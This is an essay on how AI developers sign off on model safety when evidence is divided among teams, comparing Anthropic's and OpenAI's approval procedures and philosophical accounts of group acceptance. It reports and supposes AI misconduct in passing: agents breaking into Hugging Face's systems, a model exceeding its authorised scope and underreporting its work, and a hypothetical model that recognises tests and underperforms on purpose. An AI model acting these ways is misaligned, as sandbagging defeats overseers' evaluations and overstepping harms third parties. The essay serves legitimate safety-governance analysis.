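# Collective sign-off on AI safety decisions when the evidence is divided among teams

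## The approval decision and why no one holds all the evidence

Sign-off is an organisation's formal approval of a step in developing or deploying a product. At a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, the product is a trained model. The signatories, the people or bodies whose approval the company requires, must decide whether the model is safe enough for the next step. They answer for the whole model, but the evidence is divided among several groups. One team has measured what the model can do, another has tried to break its safeguards, and an outside laboratory may have run its own tests. Some of this evidence takes years of training to understand, and the signatories may not read some of it at all.

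### What the developer approves

A model comes up for approval more than once. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets AI safety law in California and the European Union, OpenAI may approve a model's continued development, internal use or deployment once it judges the risk acceptable.

Each step brings its own dangers. During training, a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and run it. Once staff start to use the model, it may write code and help build its successor. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), notes that internal tools can carry fewer restrictions than products, and that a heavily used model could have the opportunity to tamper with the evidence about its own safety. Release opens the model to the general public, including anyone who wants help with a crime.

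Anthropic gave separate answers to these questions in November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and announced a 14-day wait before it would use newly trained models in research on future ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that models Anthropic has cleared for safe internal use may continue security and safety research during those two weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei also proposed that the law require a risk assessment at the start of training and at the start of internal use, as well as at release.

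Outsiders know least about the middle decision, whether to use a system internally. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, but disclose far less about how they decide on internal use than about how they decide on release.

### One answer from graded risk

Developers measure risk in degrees. For example, OpenAI sorts the help that a model might give with biological and chemical weapons into three tiers. In the lowest tier, the model offers little more help than a search engine. In the middle tier, it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and in the top tier, it could enable an expert to develop a new one.

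The decision must be a yes or a no, because a company either takes the action, such as starting a training run or giving customers access to a model, or does not. It can limit what it approves, for instance by releasing the model gradually or only to selected users, but it must still approve or reject any particular set of terms.

In September 2026, OpenAI had to make a single release decision from mixed results for a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within the scope that users have authorised and avoiding laziness when a task meets friction. The model was less lazy than its predecessors, but it fell short on staying within scope and on reporting its work back to the user. OpenAI withheld it, so in this case an improvement on one measure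 did not make up for shortfalls on others.

It is unsettled whether that should be the general rule. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time and leave the criteria for total risk absent or implicit. Older industries have methods for judging total risk. One allows a higher risk in one place if the operator has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Such methods may not carry over well to AI, where the risks range from cyber-attacks to manipulation and discrimination and share no common unit. It is also unsettled whether a single unacceptable risk should be enough to reject the whole model.

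Under any approval rule, some risk remains after safeguards are in place, and signatories who waited for this residual risk to reach zero would never sign. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's concession that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" and his claim that the right choices can make them very small. The blogger grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". The two disagree about how much residual risk careful work would leave, and a sign-off procedure cannot settle that disagreement.

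Signatories accept a safety claim, which means they adopt it as a basis for reasoning and action, whether or not they believe it. For example, an engineer who suspects that a bridge's load rating is too high may still use it to plan the day's traffic. Philosophers disagree about what it means for a whole organisation to accept a claim.

The claim usually needs an argument behind it, and the standard form in safety engineering is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety engineering for frontier AI, traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the definition into argument, evidence, objective and scope. The objective has to be an outcome, in this case that the system is safe enough. Statements about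 the process ("we ran the best available tests") or the product ("the design meets the standard") don't amount to that claim. The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds, so a case for internal use does not carry over to release.

A claim this broad must be split into sub-claims before anyone can check it, with each sub-claim assigned to a team that answers for it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases suit mature technologies best. A safety case is less valuable where the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, and it may create false confidence because it cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of.

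### The evidence and its holders

Companies rarely publish which team holds which records, but the headings in their safety documents roughly indicate the division. Anthropic's policy sorts protective measures into security, deployment safeguards and alignment. OpenAI has separate heads for preparedness, safety systems and information security. Most of the evidence falls into five kinds.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, including things its maker would never let a customer ask for. The specialists who run them hold the questions, answers and scores. OpenAI's framework treats the results of one round of tests as a lower bound on capability, since better tools or prompting may draw out more later. Under the same framework, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level. These two positions are in tension, because a lower bound cannot by itself rule out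 greater capability. OpenAI responds by adding safety margins, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it.

Safeguard tests check whether protections hold under attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two models, has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The team that runs such tests ends up with a set of attacks, some of which work.

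An alignment assessment examines whether the model behaves as its makers intend when it has room to do otherwise. The same OpenAI report covers whether the model obeys restrictions, respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. Anthropic plans to combine behavioural tests with interpretability research, which studies the computations inside the model. Few people outside the alignment team can judge this kind of work.

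Security reviews concern the company more than the model. They cover who can access the weights and whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could copy or alter them. OpenAI lists penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, as well as vulnerability scans and outside audits. The security team holds the results.

Outside evaluators add their own findings, but their evidence has different gaps. They may hold test questions that the developer has never seen, yet lack access to the training data or the model's inner workings. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which testers who saw only a model's outputs detected too few of its risks. They add that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chooses and pays the assessor, and can sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

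### Why some evidence may not be shared

Restricted evidence is evidence that some people involved in the decision are not allowed to see. The reasons for the restriction vary, and who is excluded depends on the reason.

- **Hazardous biology.** A list of the likeliest routes to a new biological weapon would serve an attacker as well as a defender. Anthropic plans to identify the most concerning routes and to share policy recommendations for detecting and countering them with policymakers. Its rules for published reports let it withhold anything that someone could exploit to cause harm.
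- **Classified nuclear information.** OpenAI states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". A developer without cleared staff therefore cannot fully test what its own model knows.
- **Trade secrets.** Anthropic forbids its external reviewers to disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.
- **Contracts.** Anthropic withholds sensitive details about organisations with which it works, and names contractual obligations to third parties among its grounds for redaction.
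- **Personal data.** Records of how people use a model show its behaviour outside the laboratory, and they also contain what those people typed. Ziosi and colleagues describe the privacy questions as unresolved; Anthropic and OpenAI have published anonymised, high-level statistics.

Testers also have reason to keep secrets, because an evaluator that hands over its questions risks having the next model trained on them. Ziosi and colleagues use "mutual privacy" for the problem of protecting both a developer's designs and an outside tester's results, and find that researchers have barely explored it.

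Restricted evidence differs from evidence that is hard to share because it takes expertise to understand. In an afternoon, a biologist can give a lawyer a rough but usable grasp of a test result, but not if the lawyer isn't allowed to hear it. If a year of study would close a gap in the evidence, the obstacle is expertise. Anthropic's rules for external review treat the two separately. The company may divide a report among reviewers according to their subject knowledge, but it may redact text for them only where the law forbids disclosure or where disclosure would endanger its legal rights.

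The two obstacles often occur in the same file, where they are easy to confuse. A signatory who assumes a missing annex contains only technical detail may not think to ask who has read it.

### A developer with four teams

Pellworth is a fictional AI developer. It has trained a new model and wants to offer it to paying customers over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers. Its signatories must judge the overall claim that the model is safe enough for that use. Four teams are each responsible for one sub-claim.

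| Team | Sub-claim | Files that some or all of the other teams may not read |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not help an expert devise a new one. | Biology questions and answers (hazardous); results of a nuclear test by a government laboratory (classified) |
| Safeguards | Customers cannot get that help past the model's protections. | Working attacks (hazardous); customers' conversations with an earlier model (personal data) |
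| Alignment | The model follows its operators' instructions and does not work against them in secret. | Transcripts and notes that reveal how Pellworth trains its models (trade secrets) |
| Security | Nobody can copy the weights or switch off the protections unnoticed. | A contractor's penetration-test report (contract) |

Every team reads the others' conclusions, and teams share some files. The safeguards team, for example, has the capability team's list of dangerous topics because it needs one to build filters. No team may read everything, and seniority does not give people much more access. The chief executive can request any of the company's trade secrets but lacks clearance for the nuclear results, and the contract restricts the penetration-test report to the security team. An outside evaluator has also tested the model's knowledge of biology and given Pellworth a score and a written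 judgement, but has not shared its questions.

The evaluator's biology score and the capability team's own score are overlapping evidence, since both bear on the same sub-claim. If the scores differ widely, both parties know, without seeing each other's questions, that something needs explaining. Colleagues with overlapping evidence can therefore check one another even under fairly strict secrecy.

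Most of the evidence Pellworth's teams hold is complementary, meaning that the pieces bear on different parts of the overall claim or have their full weight only when someone combines them. If the security team misreads the contractor's report, no other team has a file that would show the mistake, so only the security team can catch it.

Evidence held by one team can also undermine another team's conclusion. Suppose the model fails the hardest biology questions, and the capability team concludes that it could not help an expert. Meanwhile, the alignment team has transcripts in which the model remarks that it is probably being tested and then performs worse than it can. This is plausible, since the lowest of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control already describes a model that can recognise a test if prompted and underperform if instructed, and Anthropic expects that models may become better at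 detecting and manipulating tests. Pellworth's alignment team finds no act against instructions in its transcripts and marks its sub-claim as met, without knowing how much depends on the biology score. The capability team does know, but it may not read the transcripts, and the evaluator's score is no help if the model also underperformed on that test. Both teams could recheck their own work and report it honestly without discovering that the low score may reveal very little about the model's ability.

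## Who signs at AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their steps for approving a model. At each company, specialists write an assessment and the chief executive has or shares the final say. The companies differ on who else must agree and on whether the board acts before a decision or only after it. Other developers' arrangements may differ too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison lists internal and external oversight among the recurring features but cautions that each policy is unique.

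### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's approval process centres on the Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why Anthropic thinks it may continue developing and offering them. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, a report goes through four steps.

1. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
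3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees whose purpose is to keep the company to its public mission.

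The board and the Trust therefore see the staff's objections as well as the finished argument, but normally only after the decision.

The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report in advance only when what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic concludes that AI systems across the industry already pose a high risk, and argues that its own models add little to the danger from competitors' models. The report must then also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

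Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets its terms, and so may decide whether the comparison with competitors plays a "major" role. That would let one of the two people whose power the extra approval would limit decide whether it is necessary. The board and the Trust could object when they receive the report. The policy sets out no procedure for them to reverse a decision, although a board can ordinarily overrule its executives.

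It is also unclear what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. Under the policy, they "will make the ultimate determination" together. If that means both must agree, each has a veto; otherwise, the chief executive presumably prevails. The policy also does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, and a veto is weaker if its holder can lose the job for using it.

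Approving a Risk Report is separate from approving a particular model. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and each covers all its publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated research. A new model can therefore come into use between reports. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a riskier model used only internally, it must do so within 30 days of recognising the risk.

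The policy sets out the four steps for Risk Reports and doesn't expressly extend them to these separate analyses. Between reports, the clearest authority over a single model comes from the Responsible Scaling Officer's standing duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. The next Risk Report must discuss whether internal deployments that no earlier report covered still seem reasonable, but staff may have used the model for months by then.

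According to Anthropic's record of the policy's versions, an April 2026 update expanded the Trust's role by allowing it to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The Trust has no power to block the report.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not assess whether the decisions were right, so a poor judgement that went through all the right steps would pass. Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy found lapses that such a check could catch. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The missing techniques matter more, because they could have made a model look less capable than it was.

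### Advice and decision at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse the decision.

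The advisory group works from two reports. One, the Capabilities Report, gives the results of automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, OpenAI has defined a High threshold, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, at which it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI also sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for closer study, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model.

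The Safeguards Report describes how the model could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each route to that harm, the report lists the protections and gives evidence of how well they work. It also estimates the remaining risk and notes any significant limitations in its information. The group can then recommend deployment, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other terms. It must keep its demands as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

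The group itself decides two matters. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it settles doubtful cases about whether a model falls under the framework. These early decisions can determine the outcome. If the group rules that a new model falls outside the framework, the model needs no Capabilities Report. If the threat models leave out a danger, nobody has to consider safeguards for it.

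The Safety Advisory Group has no such authority over a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and its chair, and members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group's recommendation may therefore reflect agreement among specialists from across the company, or the chair's view, given to the executive who appointed the chair.

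OpenAI's written rules limit what its leadership may approve. Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, the model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. The rules would constrain leadership more if someone else made the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

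Under its framework, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must say so publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI's leadership approves the decision, whereas Anthropic requires approval from both its board and its Trust when a decision rests heavily on a comparison with a competitor.

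The board committee may review decisions and demand reports, but the framework does not require it to do so before a release. The board could therefore reverse a decision when customers are already using the model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Internal experts write a Risk Report. | Staff compile a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. |
| Who challenges | Other staff comment, and usually trusted outsiders do too. | The Safety Advisory Group can request more tests and independent opinions. |
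| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated person |
| Who can overrule | The board and the Trust must both approve if a comparison with competitors plays a major role. The policy sets out no other power to reverse a decision. | The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. |
| What the company publishes | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions | For major deployments, test results and the reasons for the decision, plus the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold |

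Pellworth's low biology score and the alignment team's transcripts that cast doubt on it show how the two procedures handle divided evidence. Under Anthropic's procedure, someone is most likely to connect the score with the transcripts at the comment stage, but only if a commenter is allowed to read both files and thinks to compare them.

If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, OpenAI requires testers to use methods that overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Testers can apply this rule only if someone suspects sandbagging, and the capability team at Pellworth cannot read the transcripts that would raise that suspicion.

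OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches the High threshold in any of the three areas. Pellworth's model would qualify, because Pellworth's capability team already accepts that the model could help a novice make a known weapon. But if a model hid its abilities well enough to stay below the High threshold in all three areas, the requirement would not apply, even though the report might have revealed that the scores were misleading.

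### Changes at OpenAI since August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards as models approach or cross the framework's thresholds, and denied that they were only a response to the breach. The company was adding safeguards earlier in development and strengthening its monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing for monitoring at about 20%.

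In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that the Astra model had reached that threshold for cybersecurity, and still referred readers to the existing framework. OpenAI does not appear to have finished a rewrite by mid-November, so the 2025 rules remain the latest full account of who decides at the company.

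OpenAI has also described approvals at earlier stages. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a model learns from rewards for its actions. The Hugging Face incident had shown that a model can do harm before anyone has approved it for use. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The company said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

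OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI may bring the results to its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the process. If "may" means that OpenAI can skip the advisory group, the process is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope. A model could then go through more reviews without getting more scrutiny from people outside the team that did the work.

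A dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team also concerns who puts the evidence together. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture.

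OpenAI denied the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the outlet. They added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, acknowledged that it should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing.

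Neither side disputes that different senior people answer for different subjects. They disagree largely over whether the result still counts as a team. For sign-off, what the group is called matters less than whether somebody reads the evidence from all the subjects together. The three leaders all report to Jain, which helps if one of them finds something that affects another's conclusion. But a manager with many duties may see little more than each leader's summary. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to bring the evidence together, which is harder if the people who write the reports no longer work side by side.

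### What the law and the White House accord add

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 in response to two sets of rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) concerns catastrophic risks, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supports the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. Under both frameworks, the advisory group makes recommendations about deployment and leadership decides.

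The main addition is that OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Signatories who must write down these conditions have to consider in advance what would show that their judgment was wrong.

This legal framework also covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A release could therefore need a justification under the legal framework even if it raises no concern under OpenAI's own rules. However, the legal framework covers internal use only where a model might get around the controls on it.

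The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's models in the EU, form a second board that oversees systemic risk there. Material changes to the legal framework go both to them and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the Irish directors could stop a release in Europe after the chief executive had approved it worldwide, or whether they would only have a duty to ask questions.

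Anthropic also keeps its own safety rules apart from its legal duties. It writes that its policy may serve some regulatory requirements, and that separate documents cover any further or different ones. Neither company's safety policy therefore lists every legal condition that its signatories must meet.

Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord concerns oversight of safety decisions, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited its promise of independent assessments under the accord when it gave four outside organisations access to its laboratories.

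The four organisations have different tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the task, the assessors can use source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can question the staff responsible.

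This is far more than outside testers get from seeing only a model's answers, and it could give signatories evidence that OpenAI's own teams had missed. But the assessors don't become signatories, as ITPro describes access and public reports but mentions no power to approve or stop a release. The same article covers a lawsuit in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. A court may eventually rule on those allegations, but a lawsuit is no substitute for someone refusing to sign off beforehand.

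### One executive, a committee or the board

Safety decisions still require judgement, even with better tests. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research had become difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As decisions depend more on judgement, it matters more who makes them, what they know, and what they stand to gain.

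The main arguments for having a single executive sign are clear responsibility and the power to act. If one named person accepts the residual risk, nobody can later claim the decision was someone else's. A chief executive can also pay for another month of tests or a costly monitoring system, and can act within hours in an emergency. OpenAI's framework makes leadership responsible for both funding safety work and making the final decision, so the person who hears that the safeguards are too weak can order better ones.

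But the same executive answers for revenue and for the company's place among its competitors. Each delay visibly hurts both, while no one sees a disaster that the delay prevented. The executive also works from other people's summaries, so Pellworth's chief executive would sign without having read the nuclear results or the penetration-test report.

Anthropic's requirement for a second signature partly addresses the conflict of interest, because the second signatory is the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to carry out the safety policy. The requirement would be more effective if the policy made clear that either signatory can refuse to sign, and protected the officer from dismissal for refusing.

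A committee can bring together knowledge that no single executive has. Between them, the heads of Pellworth's four teams have read nearly everything the company has, and each knows which results in their own field are fragile. But members may each assume that somebody else has checked the difficult part. A committee with a veto can also hold up a decision for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as rivalry between departments. OpenAI avoids deadlock by making its group advisory and letting the chair settle disagreements, but this means that a majority of the group can't block a decision that worries them.

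Directors are further removed from the launch schedule and can dismiss the chief executive, but they know less about the model. In 2024, Anthropic dropped the idea of having its board approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical. This is a good reason to keep directors out of the choice of tests, but a weaker one for keeping them out of release decisions. Those decisions come up less often and involve questions that directors can understand, such as what would happen if the safeguards failed and whether the company could reverse the release.

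When a board acts may matter more than how much formal power it has. OpenAI's board can reverse any decision, and OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but withdrawal does not undo what users have already done with the model. If the company has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model, because anyone may have a copy.

Anthropic's board and Trust must approve some decisions in advance, but the condition for involving them is too narrow. It applies when the company acknowledges in its report that risk across the industry is high and relies on comparisons with competitors. Pellworth's most likely mistake is to report confidently that the model cannot help an expert, based on a test on which the model underperformed. Pellworth could defend that report without comparing itself with competitors, so under Anthropic's condition its directors would learn of the release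 only afterwards. A condition based on the step itself, such as the first release of a significantly more capable model, would involve the board regardless of the level of risk reported.

Anthropic recommends that third parties ultimately decide whether frontier developers' arguments for safety are adequate, preferably under regulation harmonised across countries. An outside body would have no product to launch, but it would still need the evidence, including the parts that a developer may not share, and staff who could tell whether an argument was sound or only well presented.

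Nobody can release the same model twice under different approval rules and compare the results, so the choice of rule has to be based on what is known about incentives and information. Both favour having a named executive sign and answer for the decision, and giving a veto to people whom that executive did not appoint. The veto should come before any step the company cannot reverse. Acting quickly is most valuable when a model needs to be stopped, and an executive can have the power to stop a model without having sole power to release it.

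Pellworth uses a version of this. The heads of its four teams form a release committee, which must approve the model before the chief executive can sign, and the chief executive may still refuse. The board's safety committee receives the file before the release and can block it. The four team heads have read different files but must give one answer as a committee, so they may approve a claim that at least one of them privately doubts.

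## What it takes for an organisation to accept that a model is safe

Suppose that the heads of Pellworth's capability, safeguards and alignment teams doubt the new model, each with a worry that they have not managed to turn into a finding. The head of the fourth team, security, chairs the release committee and believes that the model is safe enough to offer to paying customers. At the meeting the chair reads out that claim and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The minutes record the committee's approval, the board's safety committee lets the release go ahead, and the chief executive, who also believes the claim, signs.

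Pellworth then announces that it considers the model safe. The form proves that the chief executive signed, but it is less clear that the company holds this view. Philosophers have several accounts of what it takes for a group to hold a view, and these imply different answers for Pellworth.

### Accepting a claim without believing it

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. Someone who believes a claim is disposed to feel that it is true whenever the matter comes up, while someone who accepts it has a policy of using it as a premise in some context, whether or not they feel that it is true. A sign-off requires only acceptance. The philosophers Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, give the example of a trial lawyer who believes that the client is guilty but does not accept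 it when writing the closing argument.

Cohen regards belief as passive, so a signatory can't simply decide to believe that a model is safe. She can, however, decide to accept that it is safe and act accordingly.

Belief also comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing. This matters when a claim has several parts. Suppose a signatory gives each of Pellworth's four sub-claims a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent. She might well say that she believes each one, but the chance that all four are true is about 66% (0.9⁴), so she may not believe the overall claim. On Cohen's view, however, a person who accepts some premises also accepts whatever she can see follows from them. If she accepts each sub-claim and sees that together they imply the overall claim, she has accepted that claim too, even though she thinks it has about a one-in-three chance of being false.

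Signing off on a model without believing it is safe need not be dishonest. Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who has heard a damning rumour outside court may be unable to stop believing that the defendant is guilty, yet vote to acquit on the evidence presented. Similarly, a signatory may have a bad feeling about a model, look for a reason, and find none that she could defend to a colleague. Or she may have no feeling either way, like Pellworth's chief executive, who cannot read the nuclear results and can only decide whether to rely on them.

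Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that accepting a claim differs from merely supposing or pretending that it is true. For instance, Pellworth's head of safeguards could accept that the filters work when deciding on the release, but assume that they will fail when planning for emergencies. Someone who was only pretending that the filters work would not staff customer service and set prices based on that claim. As with a safety case, a good reason to accept a claim for one use doesn't automatically apply to another.

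Gilbert and Pilchman take a typical list of further contrasts between belief and acceptance from Kay Mathiesen. On this list, belief aims at truth, responds to evidence and should cohere with a person's other beliefs, while acceptance aims at usefulness and responds to practical goals. Acceptance would therefore be convenient for a company, but it might not reassure a regulator.

### Counting the members' beliefs

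On the simplest account of group belief, a group believes something when all or most of its members do. Philosophers call this the summative account. Anthony Quinton gave a version of it in 1975, writing that people speak metaphorically when they say that a group believes something and are really describing its members' beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* distinguishes this simple version from more complex ones, one of which also requires everyone in the group to know that most members hold the belief.

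Under the simple version, Pellworth's release committee does not believe that the model is safe, because only one of its four members does. Including the chief executive makes it two out of five. The committee doesn't believe that the model is unsafe either, since the three heads have doubts but have not concluded that it is unsafe.

The result depends heavily on who is counted. If the sales staff and the engineers who built the model mostly think it is safe, and they outnumber everyone else, then counting all employees means that the organisation accepts the model as safe, even if counting a smaller group would give the opposite answer. Cohen's version counts only the official representatives, which is closer to how companies work but leaves open whether directors count as well as executives.

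Margaret Gilbert criticised the whole approach in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) and has since developed an alternative. In one of her examples, Joe says "Lovely day!" to Karen to be pleasant, and Karen agrees for the same reason. If a third person then complains about the weather, Karen can properly reply that *we* think it's a lovely day, even if neither she nor Joe privately thinks so. If that is right, a group can have a view that none of its members holds.

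Gilbert also denies that counting the members who hold a view is enough to show that the group holds it. When people have a view as a group, they think they may rebuke a member who contradicts it. People in a building don't gain that standing just because most of them happen to share an opinion. If all four of Pellworth's heads had believed the model was safe but had never met to discuss it, the committee would have had no position.

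These arguments are persuasive about how people ordinarily talk, but they do less to show that a safety reviewer should ignore the headcount. Of the three main accounts, the headcount is the only one on which private doubts alone can change whether an organisation accepts that a model is safe. If three out of four specialists are sceptical, that is worth knowing when considering a release, whether or not the organisation counts as accepting that the model is safe.

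A newer account by the philosopher Mohammad Shokri still bases group belief on members' beliefs but changes what they must believe. A group believes a claim if enough of its members believe that it is true *given certain considerations that belong to the group*, and also believe that most of the others think so. Pellworth's heads could meet this condition if each thought that the company's file supported the release and that the others agreed, even if they had doubts from outside the file, such as a colleague's experience at another developer. The account is harder to apply where evidence is restricted. No head has read the whole file, so any head who judges that it supports the release must rely on the other heads for most of its contents.

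### A commitment that no member can drop alone

Gilbert's own account replaces shared belief with a joint commitment. *Group belief reconceived* (de Ridder, 2022) quotes her 1989 formulation, in which a group believes a claim if and only if its members jointly accept it. They do so when each has openly expressed a commitment to accept the claim together with the others, provided the others are willing too, and this is common knowledge among them. Common knowledge means, roughly, that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it.

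More recently, Gilbert has written that the members must be "jointly committed to believe that p as a body", where p is the claim. They agree to speak and act, as far as possible, like parts of a single believer. De Ridder notes that, in Gilbert's view, only the wording has changed.

No member can cancel the commitment alone, unless the members had a prior understanding that allows it. Each owes it to the others to act in line with the commitment, so they can rebuke a member who doesn't. A member who disagrees may still say so, but must make clear that the view is personal, with words like "Personally, I doubt it". Members don't have to believe the claim, and they can join in for various reasons. Gilbert and Pilchman mention wanting to end the discussion and deferring to someone more powerful.

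Neither motive would be surprising at a meeting about a delayed product, and neither would prevent Pellworth's committee from believing, in Gilbert's sense, that the model is safe. The silence could prevent it, because the members must openly express their readiness, and silence does that only if everyone present understands it that way. If the chair has always treated silence as assent, and all four heads know this, the committee probably has a joint commitment. If one head thought the chair was asking for objections to the agenda, the committee has no joint commitment, even though the minutes would be the same.

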